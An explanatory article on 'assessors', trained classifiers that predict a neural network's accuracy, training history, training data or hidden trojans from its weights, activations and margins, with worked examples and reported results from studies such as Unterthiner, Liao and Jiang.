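# Using trained classifiers to assess other machine-learning models from their internal statistics

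## What an assessor is and how one is built

An assessor is a trained model that predicts something about another neural network as a whole, such as its accuracy on new data, the dataset it was trained on, or whether someone has planted a hidden fault in it. Its input is a fixed-length list of numbers computed from that network. A learning algorithm finds the rule that links these numbers to the property, using hundreds or thousands of example networks for which the builder already has the right answer.

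Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021) introduced the term "assessor" in *ML4ML* to distinguish the model doing the testing from the models under test. Other researchers had already built such models under other names, the oldest of which is "meta-classifier". Much of the work concerns small image classifiers, because few people can afford to train thousands of large ones.

### Weights, layers and activations

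A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds constants called biases, and usually passes the results through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the input to the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples with known answers. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

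Many papers, including *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020), use "weights" to mean all the trained numbers, biases included. Hyperparameters, or training settings, are the choices people make before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment.

These numbers carry traces of the training data. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) illustrate this in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* with a textbook example. A network with eight inputs, a middle layer of three units and eight outputs is trained to copy an input that always consists of seven zeros and a single one. After training, the pattern with the one in first place produces middle activations of 0.89, 0.04 and 0.08, which round to 1-0-0. The pattern with the one in second place produces 0.15, 0.99 and 0.99, or 0-1-1, and the other six patterns produce the six remaining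 binary codes. Anybody can tell from the middle layer that the training set held eight distinct examples. Nobody can do this by eye with thousands of weights, so Ateniese and colleagues trained a classifier to do it.

### The five parts

An assessor needs a population of models, a label for each, a summary function, a learner, and a way to apply the result to a new model. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers et al., 2020) clearly illustrates all five.

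The model population is a collection of trained networks, M₁ to M_N. Unterthiner and colleagues at Google trained about 30,000 small convolutional networks (image classifiers whose layers slide small filters across the picture) on each of four image datasets. Each network had 4,970 weights and its own randomly drawn training settings.

Each network Mᵢ then needs a label yᵢ, the value of the property that the assessor must predict. Here, yᵢ is the share of unseen test images that the network classifies correctly.

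The summary function s turns a network into a fixed-length list of numbers. One summary in this study separates the filter weights and biases of each of the four layers, giving eight groups. For each group it records the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles. This gives 8 × 7 = 56 numbers per network.

The learner g is an ordinary machine-learning method that maps the summary to a prediction. The best results here came from a large set of decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the 56 numbers) whose outputs the method adds up. Fitting g means choosing the version that brings its predictions closest to the labels, in this case by making the average squared error small:

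(1/N) Σᵢ (g(s(Mᵢ)) − yᵢ)²

The last step is to compute s(M) for a new network M and take g(s(M)) as the estimate of its accuracy, which requires no test images.

The learner is often a standard algorithm. Ateniese and colleagues used a single decision tree, and Liao and colleagues used standard tree methods at their default settings. Researchers put more of their ingenuity into s, which can draw on the weights, the activations, or the network's answers to chosen inputs. This choice also determines what access the user needs. The user needs the weights file to summarize the weights, but only permission to send the network some inputs to summarize its answers.

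g cannot use anything that s leaves out. If the filter weights within one layer were shuffled, the network would very probably stop working, yet all 56 numbers, and so the predicted accuracy, would stay exactly the same. This matters less because Unterthiner and colleagues restrict the problem from the start to weights that training can produce, and training does not shuffle weights this way. Still, an assessor's rule holds for a certain population of networks and may not hold outside it.

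### Three ways of scoring an assessor

A builder has to test an assessor on networks that weren't used to fit it. When the population is small, the usual method is cross-validation. The builder splits the population into k equal parts, fits the assessor on all but one, and scores it on the part left out. The builder repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the scores. With 600 networks and k = 3, each round uses 400 networks for fitting and the other 200 for scoring.

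For a property that is a quantity, such as accuracy, the common score is R-squared, the share of variation explained. It compares the assessor's squared error with that of the best constant guess, which is the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the assessor) / (squared error of the best constant guess)

If three networks have accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% and the assessor predicts 42%, 50% and 58%, its squared errors add up to 8. Always guessing the mean accuracy, 50%, would give a total of 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. An R² of zero or less means the assessor does no better than always guessing the mean.

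For a yes-or-no property, many papers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect assessor has an AUC of 1.0. Suppose two faulty networks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The faulty network scores higher in three of the four possible faulty-sound pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

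### Test sets, formulas and probes

The usual way to judge a network is to run it on labelled examples it has not seen and count the correct answers. This is hard to beat for measuring plain accuracy, and Unterthiner and colleagues expect it would be a "very strong baseline". They looked at weights alone mainly because they hoped to learn something about how networks train.

However, a test set measures only the behaviour that its examples bring out. A trojan is hidden behaviour planted in a network that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that handles normal signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. Ordinary test images do not contain the sticker, so the network passes the test.

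Another established practice is to apply a fixed formula to the network's internals, without training anything. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, derive indicators of quality from the weight matrices alone, using their norms (a measure of overall size) and their singular values (which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions). Why this works is still an open question, which *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) addresses. A formula needs no population of networks and no labels, and it cannot pick up the quirks of one particular collection. But whoever designs it has to know in advance what to compute, and a single score discards a lot of information. For example, Liao and colleagues found twelve networks with almost the same "robust accuracy" (the share of test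 images that a network classifies correctly under every rotation in a set) whose responses to rotation formed visibly different patterns.

Input probes are the easiest to confuse with assessors, since both may work on activations. An input probe is a classifier that uses one model's activations to judge single inputs or answers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version. To build one, a researcher runs many inputs through one network, saves one layer's activations for each, and fits a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the input. *LPASS* (2025) mentions a probe that predicts the number of lines in a piece of code from a language model's activations.

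A probe is trained on many inputs to the same network, while an assessor is trained on many networks. A probe produces an output for each input, and an assessor produces one for the whole network. Unterthiner and colleagues compare their work with that of DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019), who used a probe to predict from activations whether a network would misclassify a particular image. Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction in trojan detection, between input-level detectors, which flag an input that would set off a trojan, and model-level detectors, which flag a network that contains one.

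Probes can still contribute to a judgement of the whole network. The accuracies of probes fitted at every layer show how easy the classes are to separate at each depth. Those accuracies could also go into a summary s(M), but learning what they imply about some further property would require a population of other networks labelled for that property.

### When an assessor could earn its cost

An assessor can't make its first prediction until a whole population of networks has been trained and labeled. Liao and colleagues used 600 networks, Eilertsen and colleagues 16,000, and Unterthiner and colleagues nearly 120,000. Someone who wants to know the accuracy of a single network and has a good test set is better off running the test.

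The case for using an assessor is stronger when there is no labelled data to test on. Public repositories hold many trained models with little or no documentation, and a user may not know what a fair test would be. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that uses the weights of undocumented models on Hugging Face, the largest such repository, to predict their accuracy.

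An assessor is also better for a property that ordinary tests miss, most obviously a trojan. The alternative in that case is another specialised detector, and the choice between them depends on how many assumptions each makes about the trojan.

An assessor is also useful when there are many networks to check. Once g is fitted, assessing another network requires only computing s(M), and Unterthiner and colleagues note that for a summary of weights this can take less work than running the network over a dataset. Xu and colleagues consider a model marketplace operator who wants to vet every model in the store. For such a user, the work of training the population is spread over thousands of verdicts. Training the population may also take less work than training the models under inspection, because the example networks that Xu and colleagues train can perform much worse and need only a small fraction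 of the data. Liao and colleagues expect populations to build up as a by-product of normal development, because teams train many versions of a model anyway.

### What assessors predict

The properties in the literature fall into four broad kinds, and each has its own source of labels.

| Kind of property | Example | Where the label comes from | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of behaviour | Accuracy on new images | Measurement on a labelled test set | Unterthiner and colleagues |
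| Quality of behaviour | Invariance to rotation | Majority vote of three professionals | Liao and colleagues |
| Training history | Optimizer (the method that adjusts the weights), starting values | Record of the settings used | Eilertsen and colleagues |
| Training data | Whether Google traffic was in the training set | The builder's own choice of training data | Ateniese and colleagues |
| Hidden faults | Presence of a trojan | The builder plants trojans in some networks and leaves others clean | Xu and colleagues |

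These labels are not equally reliable. Training settings are recorded, and a builder who has planted a trojan knows it is there, but doesn't know whether other people's trojans would resemble it. The vote is the least reliable, partly because the voters looked at the same patterns the assessor receives, which makes the test somewhat circular.

### Where the idea and its names come from

The meta-classifier began in computer security. Ateniese and colleagues wanted to know whether a company that sells a trained classifier also reveals facts about its training data. Their procedure was already much like the modern one. They assembled many training sets, some with a property and some without, and trained a classifier on each. They then converted every classifier into lists of numbers, labeled each list by whether the training set had the property, and trained a decision tree on the labeled lists.

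One experiment used 70 support vector machines trained to tell web traffic from domain-name lookups. A support vector machine is a classifier that keeps, as part of the model, the training examples nearest to the border between its classes. For 35 of the machines, all the web traffic in the training data went to Google's search engine, and for the other 35 none of it did. A decision tree then classified the machines' 5,291 stored examples one at a time. Under cross-validation, 95% of the examples it labelled "Google" were labelled correctly, and it found 93% of the Google examples. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the tree judged individual examples rather than whole classifiers. The examples were also training data, so the tree could pick out Google traffic more or less directly.

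Their speech recognition experiment is harder to dismiss, because the tree's only inputs were fitted parameters. The tree predicted whether the speakers in the training recordings had Indian accents. It was right in 922 of 1,016 cases (91%), while always answering "not Indian" would have been right in 76%. Each case was the model of a single speech sound, so this experiment too did not assess a whole recogniser. Ateniese and colleagues also concede that they used strongly biased training sets, which a commercial product would be unlikely to have.

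Later authors kept the idea and renamed it. *Towards Reverse-Engineering* (2017) credits Ateniese and colleagues with an earlier "metamodel" and extends the approach from training data to a network's architecture and training procedure. Xu and colleagues call the general method "meta neural analysis" and the labelled examples that the builder trains "shadow models". "ML4ML", in the title of Liao and colleagues' paper, stands for machine learning for machine learning. Han and colleagues put much of this work under "weight space learning". They write the scheme as z = φ(θ) followed by y = g(z), where θ stands for the weights, and call φ and g together a meta-model. They also rightly complain that similar ideas have unrelated names.

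Privacy researchers call the same technique a "property inference attack". In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) doubts that it threatens individuals much, because a fact about a whole training set seldom reveals anything about one person in it.

The word "assessor" has a second meaning that is now probably the more common one in work on AI evaluation. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, use it for a model that estimates how a given system will do on a given new problem. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, stress that such an assessor works in advance, without running the system. For example, it might predict how safe a self-driving car will be on a specific journey. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General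 Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply the idea to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They rate every test question on 18 scales of what it demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. They then predict, for each question, whether a particular model will answer correctly, using these ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, but not the model's weights or activations.

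## Reading activations under altered inputs: testing invariance

A network's activations are the natural place to look for some properties, such as invariance, the degree to which a model's response stays the same when an input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, a photograph of a cat tilted by ten degrees is still a photograph of a cat. Not every task calls for invariance. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, Liao (2024) points out that a model for judging the size of vegetables must not be invariant to size.

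Strictly, a network M is invariant to rotation if M(x) = M(y) for every two inputs x and y that differ only in rotation. Nobody can check every such pair, and hardly any network would pass, so testers estimate how far a network falls short. A common estimate is robust accuracy. With m test images x₁ to x_m and alterations t₁ to t_n, it is

Φ = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ c(xᵢ, tⱼ)

where c is 1 if the network puts both xᵢ and its altered version tⱼ(xᵢ) in the correct class, and 0 otherwise. Because of the product, an image that the network gets wrong only at 15° counts the same as one it gets wrong at every angle. Φ also leaves out everything that happens inside the network. Liao and colleagues built their assessors to use this missing detail.

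### Building the variance matrix

The method starts with an ordered list of alterations. For rotation, Liao and colleagues used 31, one for each whole degree from −15° to 15°. They varied brightness from −30% to +30% and size from 70% to 130%, both in steps of two percentage points.

The tester runs all 31 versions of every test image through the network and records the output, which gives each class a confidence between 0 and 1. The tester also records activations from the last two convolutional layers, which come before the output. A layer has many activations, so the method reduces them to a single number f, either the largest activation or the mean.

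The tester then compares the alterations in pairs. For alterations i and j, the entry is the root mean square of the difference in f over all m images:

δᵢⱼ = √( (1/m) Σₖ [f(tᵢ(xₖ)) − f(tⱼ(xₖ))]² )

Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling. It also gives large differences extra weight, so a few odd images can distort an entry.

The 31 × 31 table of these entries is the variance matrix. Its diagonal is zero because each alteration is compared with itself, and δᵢⱼ equals δⱼᵢ, which leaves 465 distinct off-diagonal entries. In a well-behaved network, the entries grow steadily with distance from the diagonal and peak where −15° is compared with 15°. Some networks don't follow this pattern. In one published example, −15° and 15° each differ more from the upright image than from each other. One possible cause is that rotating a picture also crops or fills its corners equally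 in both directions.

Liao and colleagues compute five matrices for each network. They use the largest value at the two convolutional layers and the output, and the mean only at the convolutional layers. The mean would be useless at the output because the confidences there always add up to one.

They also derive what an entry measures. If f has the same distribution under both alterations, then

δᵢⱼ² / 2 = Var(f) × (1 − ρᵢⱼ)

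where Var(f) is the variance of the signal across images and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between its values under the two alterations. An entry is small when the signal rises and falls in step from image to image under both alterations. It is also small when the signal hardly varies at all, so a network that is almost certain of everything gets low entries at the output whatever it answers.

The output matrix also doesn't show whether the predicted class changed, because it compares only the largest confidence values. If a network classifies the upright picture as a cat with confidence 0.9 and the tilted one as a dog with confidence 0.9, the difference is zero. The matrix therefore can't replace a count of correct answers, although it may well add useful information to that count.

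### A worked example

Take just three alterations and two images, with these top confidences:

| | −15° | 0° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second image | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Between −15° and 0°, the confidence differs by 0.3 for the first image and 0.4 for the second. The mean of the squares is (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125, and its square root is 0.354. The same steps for the other two pairs complete the matrix:

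| | −15° | 0° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | 0 | 0.354 | 0.316 |
| 0° | 0.354 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 15° | 0.316 | 0.071 | 0 |

The mean of the three distinct entries is (0.354 + 0.071 + 0.316)/3 = 0.247. Liao and colleagues treat any entry above 0.15 as a significant difference. Two of the three entries exceed that threshold, a share of 0.67.

The mean alone suggests that the network is moderately sensitive to rotation. In the matrix, both large entries involve −15°, which shows that the network loses a lot of confidence at that angle and barely responds to a turn to 15°. A second network with 0.247 in all three places would have the same mean, although its share above the threshold would be 1. If both networks classify every version of both images correctly, both also have a robust accuracy of 100%. Only the matrix would show a tester that −15° needs investigating. The training images may,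 for example, have included no tilts in that direction.

### From five matrices to 80 numbers

Five matrices contain 2,325 distinct entries, far too many for a learner trained on only about 100 networks. Liao and colleagues therefore describe each matrix by 16 features, which gives 80 numbers per network.

Four features describe the general size of the entries: the mean, the mean of the squares, the standard deviation and the share above 0.15. A fifth measures how much the entries change when the tester leaves out a tenth of the images. Another eight describe gradients, the steps from one entry to the next along the rows, columns and diagonals, and one more combines these eight into an overall score.

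The last two features are discontinuity and asymmetry. Discontinuity compares entries for pairs of alterations that are the same distance apart. If the network responds smoothly, turning a picture from 3° to 4° should change the signal about as much as turning it from −15° to −14°. Asymmetry compares the negative side with the positive side. In the worked example, the published formula gives an asymmetry of 2 × |0.354 − 0.071| / 0.247, or about 2.3. The second network, with three equal entries, would have an asymmetry of zero.

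One weakness of the features is their fixed threshold. Confidences can't differ by more than 1, but activations have no fixed scale. In one network under rotation, the entries averaged 0.088 at the output and 0.934 for the largest activation in the last convolutional layer. In another network, under changes of brightness, the entries for that layer averaged 0.026. A threshold of 0.15 probably counts nearly every entry for the layer in the first network and almost none in the second.

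Some features also need more test images than others. When Liao and colleagues used only a tenth of the images for one network, the mean at the output barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.085, but the asymmetry rose from 0.029 to 0.074.

The 80 numbers are the input to one of four standard learners. The first is a single decision tree. The second, a random forest, fits many trees to random samples of the networks and combines their predictions. The third, AdaBoost, builds trees in sequence, each concentrating on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. The fourth, linear regression, computes a weighted sum of the 80 numbers and predicts "variant" if the result is above 0.5.

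### Results on 600 networks

The population consists of 450 networks of a standard design called VGG13bn, trained on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 150 smaller ones called CNN5, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits). Liao and colleagues varied the training settings widely, including how much they rotated, brightened or resized the training images. They also spoiled some networks on purpose, for instance by adding wrong labels or test images to the training set. Three professionals then voted on whether each network was invariant or variant.

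They made four roughly balanced sets of 150 networks from this population. Each round of cross-validation used 100 networks for fitting and 50 for scoring, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table gives the average percentage of networks on which the assessor matched the vote. The formula in the second-to-last row is robust accuracy, with the cut-off that worked best on the training networks. The logistic regression comes from Liao's thesis, and the last row follows from the published label counts.

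| Method | Rotation, VGG13bn | Rotation, CNN5 | Brightness, VGG13bn | Size, VGG13bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 91.3% | 87.7% | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| AdaBoost | 89.9% | 85.5% | 89.9% | 93.9% |
| Decision tree | 84.7% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 91.3% |
| Logistic regression | 78.4% | 64.1% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Linear regression | 75.5% | 68.3% | 72.7% | 78.8% |
| Robust accuracy with a cut-off | 76.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
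| Always the commoner label | 56.0% | 57.3% | 52.0% | 62.7% |

The random forest beats the formula by 12 to 16 points on the three VGG13bn sets. It leads by only 4 points on the digit networks, or about six networks out of 150, and the single decision tree does no better than the formula there. Liao and colleagues leave open whether the network design, the digits or the training of the assessors explains these weaker results.

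Linear regression does worst among the learners in three of the four sets, even though it receives the same 80 numbers as the forest. Liao and colleagues conclude from the tree methods' lead that their features are well chosen, but overfitting is a simpler explanation for the gap. Linear regression has to fit 80 weights and a constant to 100 networks, so it can almost memorise them. The forest's good results do show that the features contain something useful, but the regression's poor results are little evidence for or against that.

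The assessors do not seem to depend on particular test images. Liao and colleagues computed the training networks' matrices from one half of the images and the test networks' matrices from the other half, and the forest still scored between 87% and 94%.

Training an assessor on more networks of the same kind might not help much. In a test reported in Liao's thesis, an assessor reached 77.5% with a tenth of the training networks, 87.0% with three tenths and 88.0% with all of them. In listing the limitations, Liao puts more weight on variety, calling for more validation on other network designs and datasets, and for a larger collection of models trained on bigger datasets such as ImageNet.

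Liao and colleagues also ran the test on all 450 VGG13bn networks, most of which are variant. Here the formula is much more accurate:

| Method | Rotation | Brightness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Decision tree | 93.5% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Linear regression | 94.8% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| Robust accuracy with a cut-off | 92.2% | 93.1% | 92.8% |

Much of this rise comes from the mix of networks. Two thirds of them come from the sets built for the other two alterations, so most are easy cases. If none of those networks counts as invariant to the alteration under test, always answering "variant" would be right 83% to 88% of the time. The forest's lead over the formula shrinks to between 4 and 6 points, but the formula also makes fewer errors here. The forest eliminates 61% to 86% of those errors, compared with 58% to 75% on the balanced VGG13bn sets, so its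 advantage is about as large as before. The 99% figure alone would make the forest look better than it is.

### Twelve networks with nearly the same score

Liao and colleagues picked twelve networks to show what robust accuracy misses. All twelve use the VGG13bn design and have a robust accuracy under rotation between 64.3% and 68.0%. The experts judged five of them invariant and seven variant. The table below shows five of the twelve. Discontinuity is measured on the largest activation in the second-last convolutional layer, and asymmetry on the mean activation in the last one.

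| Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rotation in training, known faults | Discontinuity | Asymmetry | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 66.3% | Up to 15°, extreme activations | 0.936 | 0.047 | Variant |
| 13 | 89.4% | 67.4% | Up to 15° | 0.929 | 0.007 | Invariant |
| 17 | 89.1% | 67.7% | Up to 10° | 1.345 | 0.012 | Variant |
| 73 | 91.5% | 67.5% | Up to 5°, some wrong labels | 2.416 | 0.041 | Variant |
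| 96 | 85.8% | 65.5% | Up to 90° | 0.758 | 0.008 | Invariant |

Networks 1 and 13 best show why the matrices are useful. They have the same recorded training settings and accuracy, and their robust accuracy differs by about one point. But network 1 produces extreme activations on a few images, which make its matrix jagged. When Liao and colleagues removed those images, the matrix became smooth. The network had classified all of them correctly, with a low average confidence of about 0.23, so counting correct answers would not have revealed the problem. A tester might prefer to call such a network numerically unstable rather than a "variant".

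A discontinuity cut-off of 1.1 classifies eleven of the twelve networks as the experts did. The exception is network 1, which asymmetry distinguishes from the others. The best possible cut-off on robust accuracy classifies nine of the twelve correctly.

Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy, however, separates the invariant networks from the variant ones as well as discontinuity does. Robust accuracy depends on ordinary accuracy as well as on invariance, because a network can't stay right about a tilted image if it was wrong about the upright one. The division removes most of this effect and gives the share of correctly classified images that stay correct at every angle. This share is between 75.4% and 77.3% for the five invariant networks, and between 70.9% and 74.5% for six of the seven variant ones. The seventh, network 17, is at 76.0%, within the range of the invariant networks.

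Twelve networks, with cut-offs chosen afterwards, provide very little evidence for either method. The example is also weaker than it looks. It shows that robust accuracy alone is a poor measure of invariance, but not whether a variance matrix is needed to fix the problem.

### Do the matrices add information?

Some of the information in the matrices repeats the formula. Across the networks, the mean squared entry at the output has a correlation of −0.63 with robust accuracy, so a linear relation between the two accounts for about 40% of the variation in either. At the last convolutional layer, the correlation is only −0.10, which accounts for about 1%. The deeper matrices therefore contain a lot of information that robust accuracy does not. This could be useful information about invariance, or it could be unimportant differences between networks.

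The assessors' higher scores are evidence that it is useful, but the evidence is weaker because the experts had seen the matrices before they voted.

The comparison also lacks an intermediate baseline. It sets a single number with a single cut-off against a forest that uses 80 numbers, some of them from hidden layers. A fairer baseline would be a forest given the network's accuracy at each of the 31 angles, which shows where the mistakes fall without using any activations. If the matrices still gave better results, the hidden layers would account for the difference. Liao and colleagues did not run this test, nor did they check whether their assessors predict anything that an independent experiment could measure, such as accuracy on a new collection of tilted photographs.

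So the matrices clearly help to predict how experts who have seen them will vote. They plausibly also help to predict how a network will behave in use, though nobody has yet measured how much. The fault they expose in network 1 is a good example.

### Comparing classifiers instead of signals

Liao and Cheung (2022), in *Automated Invariance Testing for Machine Learning Models Using Sparse Linear Layers*, keep the matrix but change what goes into it. They use the network as a feature extractor, keeping everything up to its final list of features and fitting new linear classifiers on top. They alter all the training images in the same way, say by rotating them to −15°, fit one series of classifiers to the result, and then repeat the process for the next angle.

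Each classifier minimises

L + λ [ (1 − α) ‖θ‖₂² / 2 + α ‖θ‖₁ ]

where L is the classifier's error and θ stands for its weights. The expression in brackets is a penalty on large weights, and its second half pushes many of them to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer weights in use, and α sets the balance between the two halves. Liao's thesis explains why the classifiers have to be sparse. Ordinary linear classifiers come out differently from one run to the next and use at least 60% of the features, so comparing two of them reveals little.

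The entry δᵢⱼ is now the distance between the classifiers for alterations i and j. The matrix therefore measures whether the same features remain useful for telling the classes apart, whereas the original measured how much rotating the image changes the signals.

Liao and Cheung also use the sparse classifiers for a second check, which they call associativity. They merge the classifiers for the separate angles by taking the largest value of each weight, then compare the result with a classifier fitted to all the rotated images at once. The two should be close if the same features work at every angle.

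The thesis applies the method to the same 600 networks but does not train an assessor on the new matrices. It reports only how well two professionals agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement rose from 0.195 when they looked at a few random examples to 0.683 with the matrices and classifiers, and to 0.708 when they also had the associativity score. Agreement doesn't show that their judgments were correct, and the thesis gives no accuracy to compare with the forest's 88% to 95%, so it remains unknown whether these matrices would make a better summary. They take more work to produce, since every assessed network needs a series of new classifiers for each alteration, whereas the original method only has to run the images through the network.

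### Backgrounds, which have no natural order

A variance matrix makes sense only if the alterations have an order. Rotations can be ordered by angle, but backgrounds such as a beach and a kitchen have no natural order. Listing the backgrounds differently changes the pattern in the matrix even though the network is the same. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022) solved this in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* by ordering backgrounds by how closely their contents relate to those of the original picture.

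First, an existing image-recognition model lists the objects in each picture, such as "sky" and "tree". The authors then build a network of links between these keywords. The strength of the link from keyword a to keyword b is

(number of pictures with both a and b) / (number of pictures with a)

A picture with only the keywords "sky" and "tree" matches few backgrounds directly. The search can follow the links to "earth", "field road" and "water", and from there to more distant keywords. The method then excludes any backgrounds that already contain an object of the same kind as the foreground object, cuts out the foreground object and pastes it onto the remaining backgrounds.

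Each test image now has a distance d from the original. Two test images at distances d₁ and d₂ give a point at (d₁, d₂), whose value is the difference in the network's signal between the two images. The points are unevenly spread, so the method fills each cell of a regular grid with an average of the nearby points, giving the nearest more weight. This grid is the variance matrix, and the rest of the procedure is much the same as for rotation.

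The population was 250 networks of several designs, trained on a nine-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. This time the experts had three labels, and judged 62 networks invariant, 70 borderline and 118 variant. The assessors were trained on two thirds of the networks and tested on the rest, over ten random splits. The random forest matched the experts in 79.7% of cases and AdaBoost in 74.8%. Worst-case accuracy, the formula-based method used for comparison, matched them in 64.4%, and always answering "variant" would match them in 47.2%.

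The forest leads by 15 points, similar to its lead for rotation. The overall figures are lower, which is unsurprising with three labels and a vaguer property. The forest's score varied by about 7.5 points from one split to another.

The thesis also reports results for other settings for filling in the grid. The forest stayed between 78.7% and 79.7%, but AdaBoost fell to 54.5% with one setting, well below the formula. The thesis concludes that the settings made no significant difference, which holds for the forest but not for AdaBoost.

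Liao and Chen's later conference paper, also titled *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, puts more emphasis on choosing the backgrounds. It measures distance with a group of image models and now uses the keyword links only to find candidates. Random backgrounds are varied but produce different patterns on every run, which makes human judgements unreliable. The most similar backgrounds give steady patterns but test very little. In the thesis, random backgrounds triggered 68% of the assessed networks' neurons, the most similar ones only 13%, and those found through keyword links 65%, though Liao concedes that counting triggered neurons is a doubtful measure of variety.

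Liao and Chen also repeat the argument from the twelve rotation networks with four new networks that have the same accuracy and worst-case accuracy. The new networks' patterns differ, and according to the thesis, the experts passed one, failed two and called the fourth borderline. The pattern for one of the failed networks suggested that it was highly confident about images it got wrong and may have relied more on the background than on the object.

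The thesis also computes Shapley values to see which features the assessor used. These values divide the credit for a prediction among the features by averaging how much each one changes the prediction when added to different combinations of the others. In the random forest that Liao examined, the two most important features were the mean of the output matrix and the share of its entries above the threshold.

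These are the two quantities from the worked example, and neither depends on how the matrix entries are arranged. This is only one forest, and the gradient and continuity features had some influence on its decisions. But the result suggests that ordering the backgrounds carefully helps people who look at the matrices more than it helps the assessor, and that a couple of simple averages of the output confidences might do nearly as well.

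## Reading class margins in hidden layers: predicting the generalization gap

The generalization gap is a network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data. Researchers have predicted it using the training images alone, whereas an invariance assessor needs altered copies of the test images. The gap exists because networks can memorise. A large enough network can learn randomly labelled images almost perfectly and then do no better than guessing on new ones, so high training accuracy doesn't show that it has learned anything useful. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the gap from how far the training images lie from the boundaries between classes, measured inside the network.

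### The margin of an image

The boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores tie. The margin of an image is its distance to that boundary, or the smallest change that would produce a tie. An image with a large margin can change a fair amount without changing the network's answer, so a network with large margins plausibly also gets similar, unseen images right. This idea has well-developed theory behind it for support vector machines but, according to the thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), not for deep networks.

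The same definition works at a hidden layer. The layers up to layer l turn an image into a list of activations, xˡ, and the remaining layers act as a classifier on that list. The margin at layer l is how far the activations would have to move to reach a tie.

Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a deep network, because the boundary is curved and has a great many dimensions. Jiang and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which treats the scores as changing at a constant rate:

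d(xˡ) = [fᵢ(xˡ) − fⱼ(xˡ)] / ‖∇fᵢ(xˡ) − ∇fⱼ(xˡ)‖₂

Here fᵢ is the score of the correct class and fⱼ is the highest score among the others, so the numerator is the correct class's lead. Each gradient ∇f lists how much a score changes per unit of each activation, so the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as the activations change. If the lead is 6 and can shrink by at most 3 per unit, the margin is 2.

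These raw distances depend on an arbitrary scale. Suppose someone multiplies one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10. In a network whose fixed function replaces negative values with zero, the two changes cancel out and every answer stays the same. But the first layer's activations are now ten times as large, so moving them by one unit changes the scores a tenth as much. The lead is still 6, the bottom of the fraction falls to 0.3, and the margin rises to 20.

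To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues compute the variance of each activation in the layer across the training images, sum the variances to get ν, and divide every margin by √ν. Multiplying the activations by 10 also multiplies √ν by 10, so the normalized margin doesn't change.

### From margins to a predicted gap

Every training image has a margin at every layer, which is far too much data for a regression on a few hundred networks. Jiang and colleagues keep five numbers per layer: the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences" that mark how far the values extend beyond the quartiles, leaving out extreme outliers. They do this for the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers, which gives 20 numbers, θ₁ to θ₂₀, however deep the network is. They leave out misclassified images, whose margins are negative, partly because the next step takes logarithms:

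predicted gap = a₁ log θ₁ + … + a₂₀ log θ₂₀ + b

Linear regression finds the 20 coefficients and the constant. This makes it a trained assessor in the full sense.

Jiang and colleagues trained 756 networks in three populations. The first has 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with gaps from 1% to 35%. The other two consist of 32-layer residual networks (ResNets), which have shortcuts that carry signals past some of their layers. The second has 216 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with gaps from 6% to 13.5%, and the third has 324 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, with gaps from 1% to 75%. The table shows the average R² under ten-fold cross-validation.

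| Summary | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers, normalized, with logarithms | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without normalization | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
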